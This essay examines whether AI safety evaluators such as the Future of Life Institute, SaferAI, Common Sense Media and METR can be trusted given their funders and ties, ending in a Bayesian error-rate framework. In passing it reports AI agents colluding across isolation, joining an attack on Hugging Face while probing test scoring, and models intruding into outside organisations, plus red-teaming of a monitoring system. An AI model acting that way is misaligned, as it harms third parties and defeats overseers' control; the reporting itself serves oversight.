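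The rounding rule has a similar effect. Anthropic's overall score was 2.66, just below the 2.7 needed for a B−, and xAI's was 0.65, just below the 0.7 needed for a D−. The published grades imply that the institute rounds down, which is a reasonable convention. If it rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B−, only Mistral would fail, and eWeek's headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), would be false.

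The choice of weights affects the middle of the ranking more than the top. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C− for current harms, compared with Meta's D−, but Meta did better in most other domains. Both Chinese companies would overtake Meta if current harms made up roughly 40% to 50% of the total instead of a sixth. Anthropic led five of the six domains and was close behind OpenAI in the other, so only an extreme set of weights could move it out of first place.

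### Who gave the grades and how companies responded

Seven experts volunteered as graders. The Future of Life Institute says it chose them for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", which presumably means that they have no ties to the companies, since some of them have strong public views on AI policy. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the index's web page. He may well have reached that view from the evidence, but seven other experts could have graded the same evidence less severely.

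Each grader decides how much each indicator counts within a domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. If three graders give a company a C and a fourth gives it an F, the average is 1.5, or a D+. Readers can't tell this case from one in which all four agreed on a D+. Publishing the grades without names would let them see the difference.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the institute's survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. A company that doesn't answer won't necessarily score much lower than one that does. Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud didn't, but their overall scores were 0.88 and 0.87. Not answering can still hide good work, since the institute says it is hard to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. The institute also says it has to assume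 that official company reports are truthful.

Mistral, which came last in its first appearance, told AFP that the index doesn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Because Mistral lets users download and modify its models, this objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. It is weaker for others, because a company with downloadable models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

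Small grade changes between editions are weak evidence about a company. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, and the institute had added a grader and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

The index is openly meant to create "reputational pressure", so its publicity matters as much as its grades. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the previous edition for Fortune under a headline about an "existential safety index", although existential safety was only one of six domains. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) led with a finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. That headline is also alarming, but readers can check it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies, whereas they can't check a C+ that way.

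Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described the index as a "third-party review". The description is accurate, but a listener might not realise that the third party campaigns for stricter rules.

### How far SaferAI agrees

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will manage severe risks. It scores each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if the framework doesn't mention the criterion to 100% (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). SaferAI decides in advance how much each criterion counts, whereas the Future of Life Institute leaves the weighting to each grader.

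In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, published a year later, ranked the five companies in the same order except that Meta and Google DeepMind were swapped. Only five of the 120 possible orderings match SaferAI's at least this closely, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance.

However, the two ratings are not independent. The index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, although the institute's panel did the scoring. Robert Trager, one of the graders, co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) with SaferAI staff. Such collaboration is normal in a small field and not improper. But SaferAI also wants to make companies more accountable for AI risks, so its agreement can't show how a rater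 with a different outlook would have ranked the companies.

The two raters' scales give very different impressions of the same kind of document. SaferAI's next assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), gave Anthropic the top score of 12 companies, but that score was only 34%. A few months later, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's framework a B−. Anthropic had rewritten the framework in the meantime, but the standard of comparison probably explains more of the difference. SaferAI compares AI companies with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risks for decades. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural for such a young field, and that a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would still score only 51%.

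### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents and campaigns for laws to protect children. When the group announced its AI ratings, it said OpenAI was among the first companies to take part (Common Sense Media, 2023). In January 2024 the two became partners on AI guidelines and teaching materials, and they later released a free course for teachers.

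OpenAI's payments under this partnership are not public. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media declined to give details, but said OpenAI was one of 21 business partners that together contributed about $10 million in a year. That was just under a third of Common Sense Media's revenue. Split equally, it would be less than $500,000 per partner, but OpenAI could have paid much more or much less.

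Common Sense Media and OpenAI have been political opponents as well as partners. In late 2025, after California's governor vetoed a child safety bill that Common Sense Media had sponsored, the group's founder, Jim Steyer, proposed a ballot measure and OpenAI proposed a rival one. They merged the measures in January 2026. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the joint campaign and was still its only funder in April, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

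In May 2026, Common Sense Media opened the Youth AI Safety Institute to test AI products that children use. KRDO reports that the institute's starting budget is $20 million a year. Its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Common Sense Media, 2026).

The table compares these dealings with Common Sense Media's ratings.

| Date | Dealings with OpenAI | OpenAI's products | Competitors |
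|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Partnership | ChatGPT: moderate risk | Claude: minimal; Gemini for children and teenagers, Perplexity: high; Meta AI, Character.AI: unacceptable |
| October 2025 | Partnership | ChatGPT: high; Sora, a video app: unacceptable | No new ratings in this report |
| May 2026 | OpenAI Foundation helps fund the new institute | ChatGPT-5: high | Claude: moderate; Gemini for schools: high; Grok: unacceptable |
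| October 2026 | OpenAI Foundation still a funder | ChatGPT for Teens: unacceptable | No new ratings in this report |

In September 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT had a better rating than Gemini or Perplexity, as the side-by-side list in Shrivastava (2025), *Google's Gemini AI reportedly unsafe for teens despite guardrails*, shows. A sceptic could point to this as a sign of a funder's influence, but the advantage over Gemini disappeared the following month. Claude, made by another funder, Anthropic, had the mildest rating in May 2026, but its rating had been milder before Anthropic helped fund the institute. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Claude as a moderate risk, up from minimal the year before.

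These ratings are good evidence that OpenAI's money did not buy lenient ratings. They can't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how Common Sense Media would have rated the same products without the money. The products also changed between ratings. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses that some of its funders make products it tests. Fowler, a member of its staff, writes in *What is AI doing to our kids* that these funders "get no say over what we publish". Even so, the institute will probably want their support again.

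### How a mixed result became an "unacceptable risk"

For its October 2026 report, the institute tried more than 4,000 prompts on ordinary accounts registered to teenagers, before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. Some protections worked. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay, recognised signs of physical danger in a user with an eating disorder, and told that user to see a doctor.

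Other results were much worse. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of the institute's mental health prompts called for a crisis response. The older ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of these cases and the teen version in 23%. But the teen version referred users to a medical or mental health professional in 58% of cases, so the failure rate depends on what counts as help. By the broader measure in Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026), the teen version missed somewhat more than a quarter of the referrals it should have made.

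Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said a chatbot should give crisis resources in 100% of such cases. Many parents would agree, but the rating depends on this standard as much as on the measurements. A rater who asked whether teenagers were safer with ChatGPT for Teens than with a web search might have given the same results a different label.

The institute also linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parents' accounts and used the teen accounts to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. None of the parents' accounts received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start only once accounts have been linked for three hours. The institute said that only some of its accounts were within that window. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the institute had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features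 had fully launched.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover accounts linked for longer than three hours, though OpenAI also mentioned a possible technical fault. Other accounts in the study, with longer conversation histories, produced four alerts, so the system worked at least sometimes. The test of new accounts shows that parents might get no warning on the first day, when many would assume they were protected. It doesn't show how often the system fails for families that have used it for months.

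Another child safety rating from 2026 reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OpenAI. TeenAegis (2026), a company that sells protection for teenagers online, gave ChatGPT the lowest risk score of ten platforms, 3.2, just ahead of Claude at 3.5. It used reports of child abuse material, court filings, regulators' actions and outside research instead of testing conversations. The two ratings measure different things, so both could be reasonable. But the TeenAegis announcement is careless in places, such as when it calls Character.AI the only platform in its "Critical" tier and then puts Grok and DeepSeek in the same tier.

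### The advantages and costs of working from outside

A watchdog doesn't need a developer's permission to test a public product or publish the results. For example, OpenAI disputed the findings of the ChatGPT for Teens report but could not redact or block them. Developers can still pressure critics in other ways, such as with subpoenas, which OpenAI has sent to several nonprofits.

Public criticism can also lead to improvements. Shrivastava reports that Google disputed parts of Common Sense Media's method for testing Gemini, but acknowledged that some responses "weren't working as intended" and added protections. Google's response is better evidence of influence than a company's rise in a ranking, which might have happened anyway.

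Watchdogs have this freedom but only limited access to information inside the companies. In the dispute over parental alerts, the institute could see only that no alert arrived, while OpenAI's internal logs could probably show when each account became eligible and whether the system detected the conversation. Similarly, when Stelling and colleagues assess safety frameworks, they can check whether a company has made a commitment but not whether it keeps it. Even a restricted evaluation by METR or Apollo Research can provide evidence about unreleased models or internal security that a watchdog cannot get.

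Advocacy groups may also have a reason to exaggerate. Alarming reports attract attention, and members and donors who worry about AI may give more to a group that confirms their fears. This incentive is plausible, but the ratings alone don't show that it has changed any grade. To establish that, researchers would need something like donation records from before and after harsh reports, or graders who scored the same evidence without knowing which group had hired them. Some ratings also don't fit a simple pattern of exaggeration. The Future of Life Institute raised Meta's grade in 2026, and Common Sense Media once rated Claude a minimal risk.

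The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, refuses corporate money, which is a stricter policy than Common Sense Media's. Like METR's policy, this protects it from companies that might withdraw their money, but not from the preferences of foundations. Refusing corporate money also doesn't make a group neutral. AI Now objects to military AI, so if it ever rated companies, it would probably mark down those with defence contracts, whoever paid for the work.

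## Whether knowing the funder lets you predict the finding

Most readers could guess how AI Now would judge a company with defence contracts. Some critics of AI evaluators make a stronger claim, that anyone who knows who funds an evaluator can predict its findings and so has little reason to read them. This structural prior depends on four premises:

1. The funder wants a particular result.
2. The funder has a lever over the evaluator, meaning something valuable that it can give or withhold.
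3. The evaluator's findings respond to that lever.
4. The response is large compared with the evidence in the report.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

### What would support each premise

A funder's investments, public statements and lobbying can show what it wants, but funders often want several things. Someone who owns shares in an AI company may hope for reassuring findings about the safety of its models and impressive findings about their abilities. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe may want alarming findings, or may just want accurate ones before donating more.

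Budgets and contracts can show whether a funder has leverage over an evaluator. That leverage is weak if the evaluator can easily replace what the funder might withdraw. Business Standard reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, blamed the organisation's trouble hiring on a shortage of talent, not money. If she is right, losing one donor would hurt METR less than it would hurt a poorer group. Developers have more leverage than donors because nobody else can supply their unreleased models.

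It is much harder to show that findings respond to a lever, since an evaluator can have a motive to soften a report and still describe its findings accurately. The best evidence comes from cases where the lever changes and the evaluator stays the same, as when Indian auditors worked under two sets of rules. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. Researchers could count how often METR disagreed with Anthropic in those reviews, then ask people with no ties to the company to review the same material, though Anthropic would have to let them see it. For now, the most direct evidence is that METR has admitted its need for companies' cooperation affected smaller judgement calls in the Frontier Risk Report. This supports the third premise, but only for modest effects.

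How well the funder predicts a finding depends on how much funding shifts scores compared with how much they vary for other reasons. Suppose evaluators score many models out of 100, and differences between the models give the scores a standard deviation of 20 points. Friendly funders raise a score by 5 points and hostile ones lower it by 5. Someone who knew only the funder could correctly guess whether a score was above or below average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If funders moved scores by 20 points, the guess would be right about 84% of the time. A 5-point bias is worth correcting, but it isn't a good reason to skip the report.

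### The dispute over METR's ties to Anthropic

METR became a test case on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei named it as an example of the embedded evaluators he wanted AI companies to let in. Two days later Bass (2026), a Substack author, attacked the idea in a long post on X, claiming that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". He argued that Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, that Good Ventures funds the organisations that support METR, and that METR therefore can't risk harming Anthropic.

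The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos repeated the post's claims without checking them, but it collected enough of the public record to test some of them.

Moskovitz confirms that his foundation, Good Ventures, holds Anthropic shares, but nobody outside it knows what they are worth. Bass put their value at more than $7.7 billion. Forbes had estimated $500 million in November 2025 and later said the holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% comes to $7.72 billion, so Bass seems to have presented an upper limit as the actual value. He also claimed that the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. Its latest available tax filing doesn't show whether this is true, because it reports $10.1 billion in assets but groups private investments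 together without naming Anthropic.

Moskovitz says the shares bring him "no personal benefit", but Bass's argument was about the foundation, which will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

The link from the foundation to METR is much weaker. METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its donors, although its list ends with "many others". Even a harsh critic, SE Gyges (2026), found little direct money, and concedes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving once funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. SE Gyges also found $10 million that came to METR from a programme at RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded. SE Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

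If the whole $10 million is part of the $71 million in commitments METR announced in August, it is about 14% of the total. This money could explain a mild report only if METR's staff softened their findings to protect Anthropic's share price, so that Good Ventures could give more to Coefficient Giving, which might then give more to RAND, which might choose METR again. Some of Moskovitz's money may reach METR by other routes, such as pooled funds, but Bass's claim of financial dependence goes well beyond the evidence.

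The personal ties are better documented. Fortune (2025) confirmed that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, had joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

Other claims spread from one article to the next. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) lists three connections between METR, Anthropic and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. All three come from the New York Post, so The Blaze doesn't independently confirm them. One is that Paul Christiano, who led the centre where METR began, used to share a house with Dario Amodei. This could matter if Christiano still influenced METR's reports.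 Another is that METR's chief scientist and several other staff came from the University of Oxford, which is almost no evidence of how they would judge Anthropic.

SE Gyges makes a more serious argument from the personal ties. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally be too conflicted to audit it, and so would a firm whose managers had that kind of history with the company's managers. By this standard, SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside from assessing Anthropic. This objection applies even if no money changes hands. SE Gyges also complains that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Those are good reasons to expect METR to miss things, but we can't use them to predict what it will say about what it does find.

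METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, which directly addresses the charge about payment. It also promises to reduce conflicts of interest from personal ties where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. Elizabeth Barnes had earlier told donors on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

Disclosing a friendship doesn't end it, so METR could go further by stating which staff took no part in an assessment because of their ties. SE Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest, which would be a useful test of METR's policy. Infobae reviewed the criticisms and reported that there was no proof that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions.

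### Why the same ties predict both alarm and leniency

Critics who think METR is too close to Anthropic disagree about how this affects its findings. One group expects the findings to be alarming. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised the Trump administration, questioned METR's independence, and others accuse Anthropic of frightening the public to get rules that hurt its competitors. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing that Amodei wants. Fortune (2026) reports a claim that Amodei sought regulation that only Anthropic could easily meet. Anthropic's communications chief called the claim "complete and utter nonsense".

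Some safety advocates who want governments to ban the development of superintelligence expect evaluators to be lenient, and they argue that evaluators hinder a ban. In their view, evaluators test companies' models for free, make the companies look supervised, and leave the public to prove that a model is dangerous when the developer should have to prove that it's safe. They also think evaluators keep quiet about the risk of human extinction to keep their access.

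Each tie can support either prediction, as the table shows.

| Tie or incentive | Why it could lead to leniency | Why it could lead to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' shares in Anthropic | Bad safety findings could lower their value | Evidence of powerful models could raise it |
| Access and free tokens | METR needs the developer's goodwill | Serious findings strengthen the case for more evaluation |
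| Friends at AI companies | Nobody likes to embarrass a friend | Some of those friends warn about AI themselves |
| Donors who fear a catastrophe | They may want to show that careful companies can manage the risk | They may give more when the danger looks greater |

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht explains how a frightening test result can serve both the evaluator and the developer, because it attracts attention for the evaluator and advertises how capable the model is. Developers can encourage such results through the access they grant and the results they choose to feature in their system cards. Leicht also expected opponents of regulation to point out that the same donors often fund both evaluators and the policy groups that call for more evaluation.

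A theory that predicts alarm and leniency equally can't be proved wrong, because any report will fit it. Bass's post comes close to offering such a theory when it claims both that METR can't risk damaging Anthropic and that the same money pays for ever louder warnings about AI. The second claim has some support outside METR. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism acknowledges that most of its funding as of 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, which has made it two grants totalling $3.7 million. Tarbell says its donors don't control its reporting. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, makes a similar accusation about groups that warn of AI's possible harms.

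The two halves of Bass's theory are consistent if METR exaggerates the dangers of AI in general but goes easy on Anthropic in particular. Someone could check this, because METR would then be milder about Anthropic than about rival companies.

METR has looked for vulnerabilities at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which allows a small comparison. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities in their three-week summer pilot at OpenAI. The summaries show no sign of favouritism, but two cases can't rule it out, and the flaws at one company may have been more serious than those at the other.

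METR's November findings about Anthropic are a harder test. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

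In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who used to work at Coefficient Giving, went further and said publicly that the models appeared to have crossed it. An evaluator that wanted to protect Anthropic could easily have accepted that they had not yet done so.

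But Anthropic also had reasons to welcome the finding. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei had called for a slowdown while METR was doing its assessment, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Evidence of rapid progress supports his argument and may also attract investors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

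The November report is therefore stronger evidence against a bias towards leniency than against a bias towards alarm. But there is some evidence against a bias towards alarm too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If Zvi is right, METR's staff changed their minds because of what they saw at Anthropic, whereas the structural argument assumes that their loyalties determined the result in advance.

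### Findings that seem to go against interest

People tend to believe a statement that harms the person making it, since few people would make one up. To apply this reasoning to an evaluator, we need to know what else it could have said and whether that would have served its interests better.

METR's trial of AI coding tools is a good example. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude models.

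METR (2025) found that the developers it studied took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

This result fits neither prediction. An evaluator that wanted to raise alarm about AI's growing power would hardly choose to report that AI slows programmers down, nor would one that wanted to please Anthropic report this about a product Anthropic sells to programmers. METR also had little room to steer the result once the trial had begun, because assignment was random, and it published the data and code.

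METR still gained from the trial, because the surprising result brought it attention and made it look impartial. The finding that developers misjudge how much AI helps them is also a good argument for independent measurement, which METR offers. But a large speed-up would have attracted attention too, so METR had a reason to publish either result. Its interest in being noticed therefore doesn't explain why it found a slowdown.

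METR reported on a second experiment in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first one now finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true speed-up was probably larger. METR decided to change the experiment's design.

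There are reasons to doubt a sceptic's claim that METR was backing away from an inconvenient result. From the start, METR had described the first trial as a snapshot of early 2025 in one particular setting, and AI tools had improved a great deal since then. METR also published an estimate it had little confidence in, along with its reasons for doubting it, when it could have announced a large speed-up or kept quiet.

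Readers can also use the first trial to question METR's later work. In informal polls and interviews for the November assessment, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's research shows how far off such impressions can be. Its estimate from benchmark scores was much lower, at 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The two figures measure different things, but a group that wanted to cause as much alarm as possible could have put the 12 in its headline.

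METR's unpaid investigation of the Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence of independence. METR embarrassed OpenAI by reporting that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR would need OpenAI's cooperation again, so it had a reason to be gentle.

But Hugging Face had made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. By the time METR arrived, neither it nor OpenAI could have played down the attack. METR had more freedom in explaining why the agents carried it out. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and readers will differ on how reassuring that is.

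METR also had something to gain from a serious finding. It exists to warn about AI agents that escape human control, and this was the clearest case so far. In September its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the attack to the U.S. Senate. We also can't infer from a harsh report on OpenAI whether METR goes easy on Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

Companies also sometimes disclose their own failures. Anthropic revealed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and disclosed a fourth intrusion in September. It then gave METR eight weeks to investigate all four, with an option to extend. These disclosures damaged Anthropic's reputation and could expose it to lawsuits, so they look like statements against interest.

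But hiding the intrusions could have cost more. If disclosure costs a company $10 million, and being caught in a cover-up would cost $50 million, disclosure is cheaper if the chance of being caught is above 20%. The organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered might have found traces in their own records, and after the Hugging Face attack people were looking for similar cases. The intrusions also supported Amodei's view that the industry was moving too fast. We can be fairly confident that they took place, because Anthropic had no good reason to invent them. But a company that admits to four intrusions could still be hiding others, or playing down how serious the four were.

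Of these cases, the developer trial is the best evidence that you can't predict METR's findings from its funding, because METR could easily have published something more convenient and nobody would have known.

### Fair and unfair questions about funding

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. If a donor with Anthropic shares had paid for the whole developer trial, the tasks would still have taken 19% longer. Anyone who doubts the result can examine the data, look for faults in the design or repeat the experiment with other developers. Finding a conflict of interest is a reason to make these checks, but it can't replace them.

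Every evaluator also has a funder. METR has donors, and Epoch AI gets most of its donations from Coefficient Giving. The critics have interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies, and writers on Substack gain readers from dramatic accusations. A rule of ignoring everyone with a stake would exclude everyone, including the people who propose it.

Knowing who funds evaluators still helps when comparing their findings. Suppose a group funded by people who fear AI and a firm paid by developers both conclude that a model can't help someone build a biological weapon. The first group's funders had less reason to want that answer, so its report adds more evidence than a second developer-paid report would.

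Powerful people can also use questions about funding to discourage criticism. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, the company sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of one of the nonprofits, Encode, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill.

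OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company acted because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the lawsuit at around the same time that several groups began campaigning against OpenAI's planned restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode said that Musk had not funded it.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask whether its opponent in court was secretly paying for a public campaign. A short request about Musk's donations could have answered that. The request for messages about a state bill had much less to do with the lawsuit, and a small nonprofit may struggle to pay lawyers to respond. OpenAI may not have meant to intimidate anyone, but other small groups could reasonably conclude that criticising the company is expensive. Even proof that Musk had paid for the campaign would not have shown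 that its objections to the restructuring were wrong.

A shared interest between Musk and a nonprofit, or between Anthropic and METR, is not evidence that one directs the other. Infobae gives this caution about METR.

It can still be reasonable to let an evaluator's funding and social ties shape how far you expect to trust its findings. When readers can't check a claim, they have to decide how far to trust the people making it, and those people's interests are relevant. Anthropic's redactions put readers of METR's November assessment in this position, and McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder for others to check. Those readers can reasonably ask about METR's friendships and donors.

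The prior should count more for some of the report's claims than for others. Outsiders can test Anthropic's public models, and Zvi points out that these models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds scores from unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so readers have little to go on except METR's judgement.

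A reader who knows about METR's ties still needs a reason to think METR is wrong in a particular direction before changing its estimate of 1.9. A reader who can argue that the ties lead METR to exaggerate should lower the estimate, and one who can argue that they make it lenient should raise it. A reader who suspects some influence but can't say which way it goes has reason to allow for a wider range than METR's 1.5 to 2.8, but not to move the estimate.

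## How to weigh a report given who paid for it

An evaluator can miss a serious problem or report one that doesn't exist. Funders and developers may make one of these mistakes more common, and readers can use simple arithmetic to work out how much this should change what they believe.

### Two error rates

Let *s* be the chance that an evaluator reports a serious problem when there is one, and *f* the chance that it reports one when there is none. A perfect evaluator would have *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.

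Imagine 1,000 AI models, of which 200 have a serious problem, so the chance that any given model has it is 20% before testing. An evaluator with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1 tests them all. It reports a problem in 160 of the 200 bad models and, wrongly, in 80 of the 800 good ones. The remaining 760 get clean reports, although 40 of them have the problem. After a clean report, the chance of a problem is 40 in 760, or about 5%. After a report of a problem, it is 160 in 240, or about 67%.

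It's often easier to do this with odds. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the problem exists than if it doesn't:

clean report: (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*)

alarming report: *s* / *f*

In this example, the ratios are 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and 0.8/0.1, or 8. Multiplying 0.25 by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, which is 67% again.

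The table adds a lenient evaluator and an alarmist one. All the error rates are illustrative, because no AI evaluator has a long enough record for anyone to measure its rates well.

| Evaluator | *s* | *f* | Chance of a problem after a clean report | After an alarming report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5% | 67% |
| Lenient | 0.4 | 0.02 | 13% | 83% |
| Alarmist | 0.95 | 0.4 | 2% | 37% |

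The lenient evaluator finds half as many real problems as the even-handed one, but its clean reports still lower the chance of a problem from 20% to 13%. Most of the alarmist's alarms are false, yet each one nearly doubles that chance. A reader who ignored both evaluators because of who funds them would lose this information. A report provides no information only if *s* and *f* are equal, for example if an evaluator gives every model a clean report.

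The pollution auditors in Gujarat came close to this. They reported 7% of particle readings as above the legal limit, while back-checks found 59%. If every violation they reported was real, they caught about 7 of every 59, so *s* was about 0.12 and *f* was zero. A clean reading then lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit only from 59% to 56%. Back-checks on an AI evaluator could produce estimates of its *s* and *f*.

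The reader's conclusion also depends on the starting chance. With the even-handed evaluator, a reader who starts at 50% should end up at 18% after a clean report and 89% after an alarming one. Two people with different starting chances can interpret the same report correctly and still disagree about the model. The starting chance should come from other evidence, such as how similar models have behaved. Readers who distrust a funder should allow for that only in *s* and *f*, because also raising the starting chance would count their distrust twice.

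### Why findings against interest count for more

An alarm from the lenient evaluator raises the chance of a problem to 83%, compared with 67% for the same alarm from the even-handed one. The lenient evaluator misses many real problems, but it hardly ever reports a false one, so its alarms have a likelihood ratio of 20 instead of 8. Similarly, a clean report from the alarmist is more reassuring than one from the even-handed evaluator, because the alarmist rarely misses a real problem.

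This works only if leniency removes a larger share of the false alarms than of the real ones. Suppose a lenient evaluator drops half of its alarms at random. Then *s* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and *f* from 0.1 to 0.05, the ratio stays at 8, and an alarm still raises the chance to 67%. An evaluator under pressure probably finds it easier to dismiss an ambiguous result than a clear one, so the alarms that remain should usually be more reliable. But that assumption might not hold if a developer tried to suppress the clearest results.

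Readers also need to ask exactly what the unwelcome finding is. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

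METR depends on Anthropic for access, so it had a reason to be gentler. But it criticised Anthropic's argument without finding that the risk was high. If Anthropic's reassurance had lowered a reader's estimate from 20% to 13%, METR's criticism is a reason to move back towards 20%, not to jump to 83%.

Developers sometimes publish unwelcome findings about themselves. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. This change is more credible than a reassuring one would have been. However, Anthropic had already disclosed those incidents, so keeping the old rating would have been hard to defend.

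### Results that never appear

The error rates describe what an evaluator finds, but someone else may decide whether the public sees it. The effect of that selection depends on how many tests took place.

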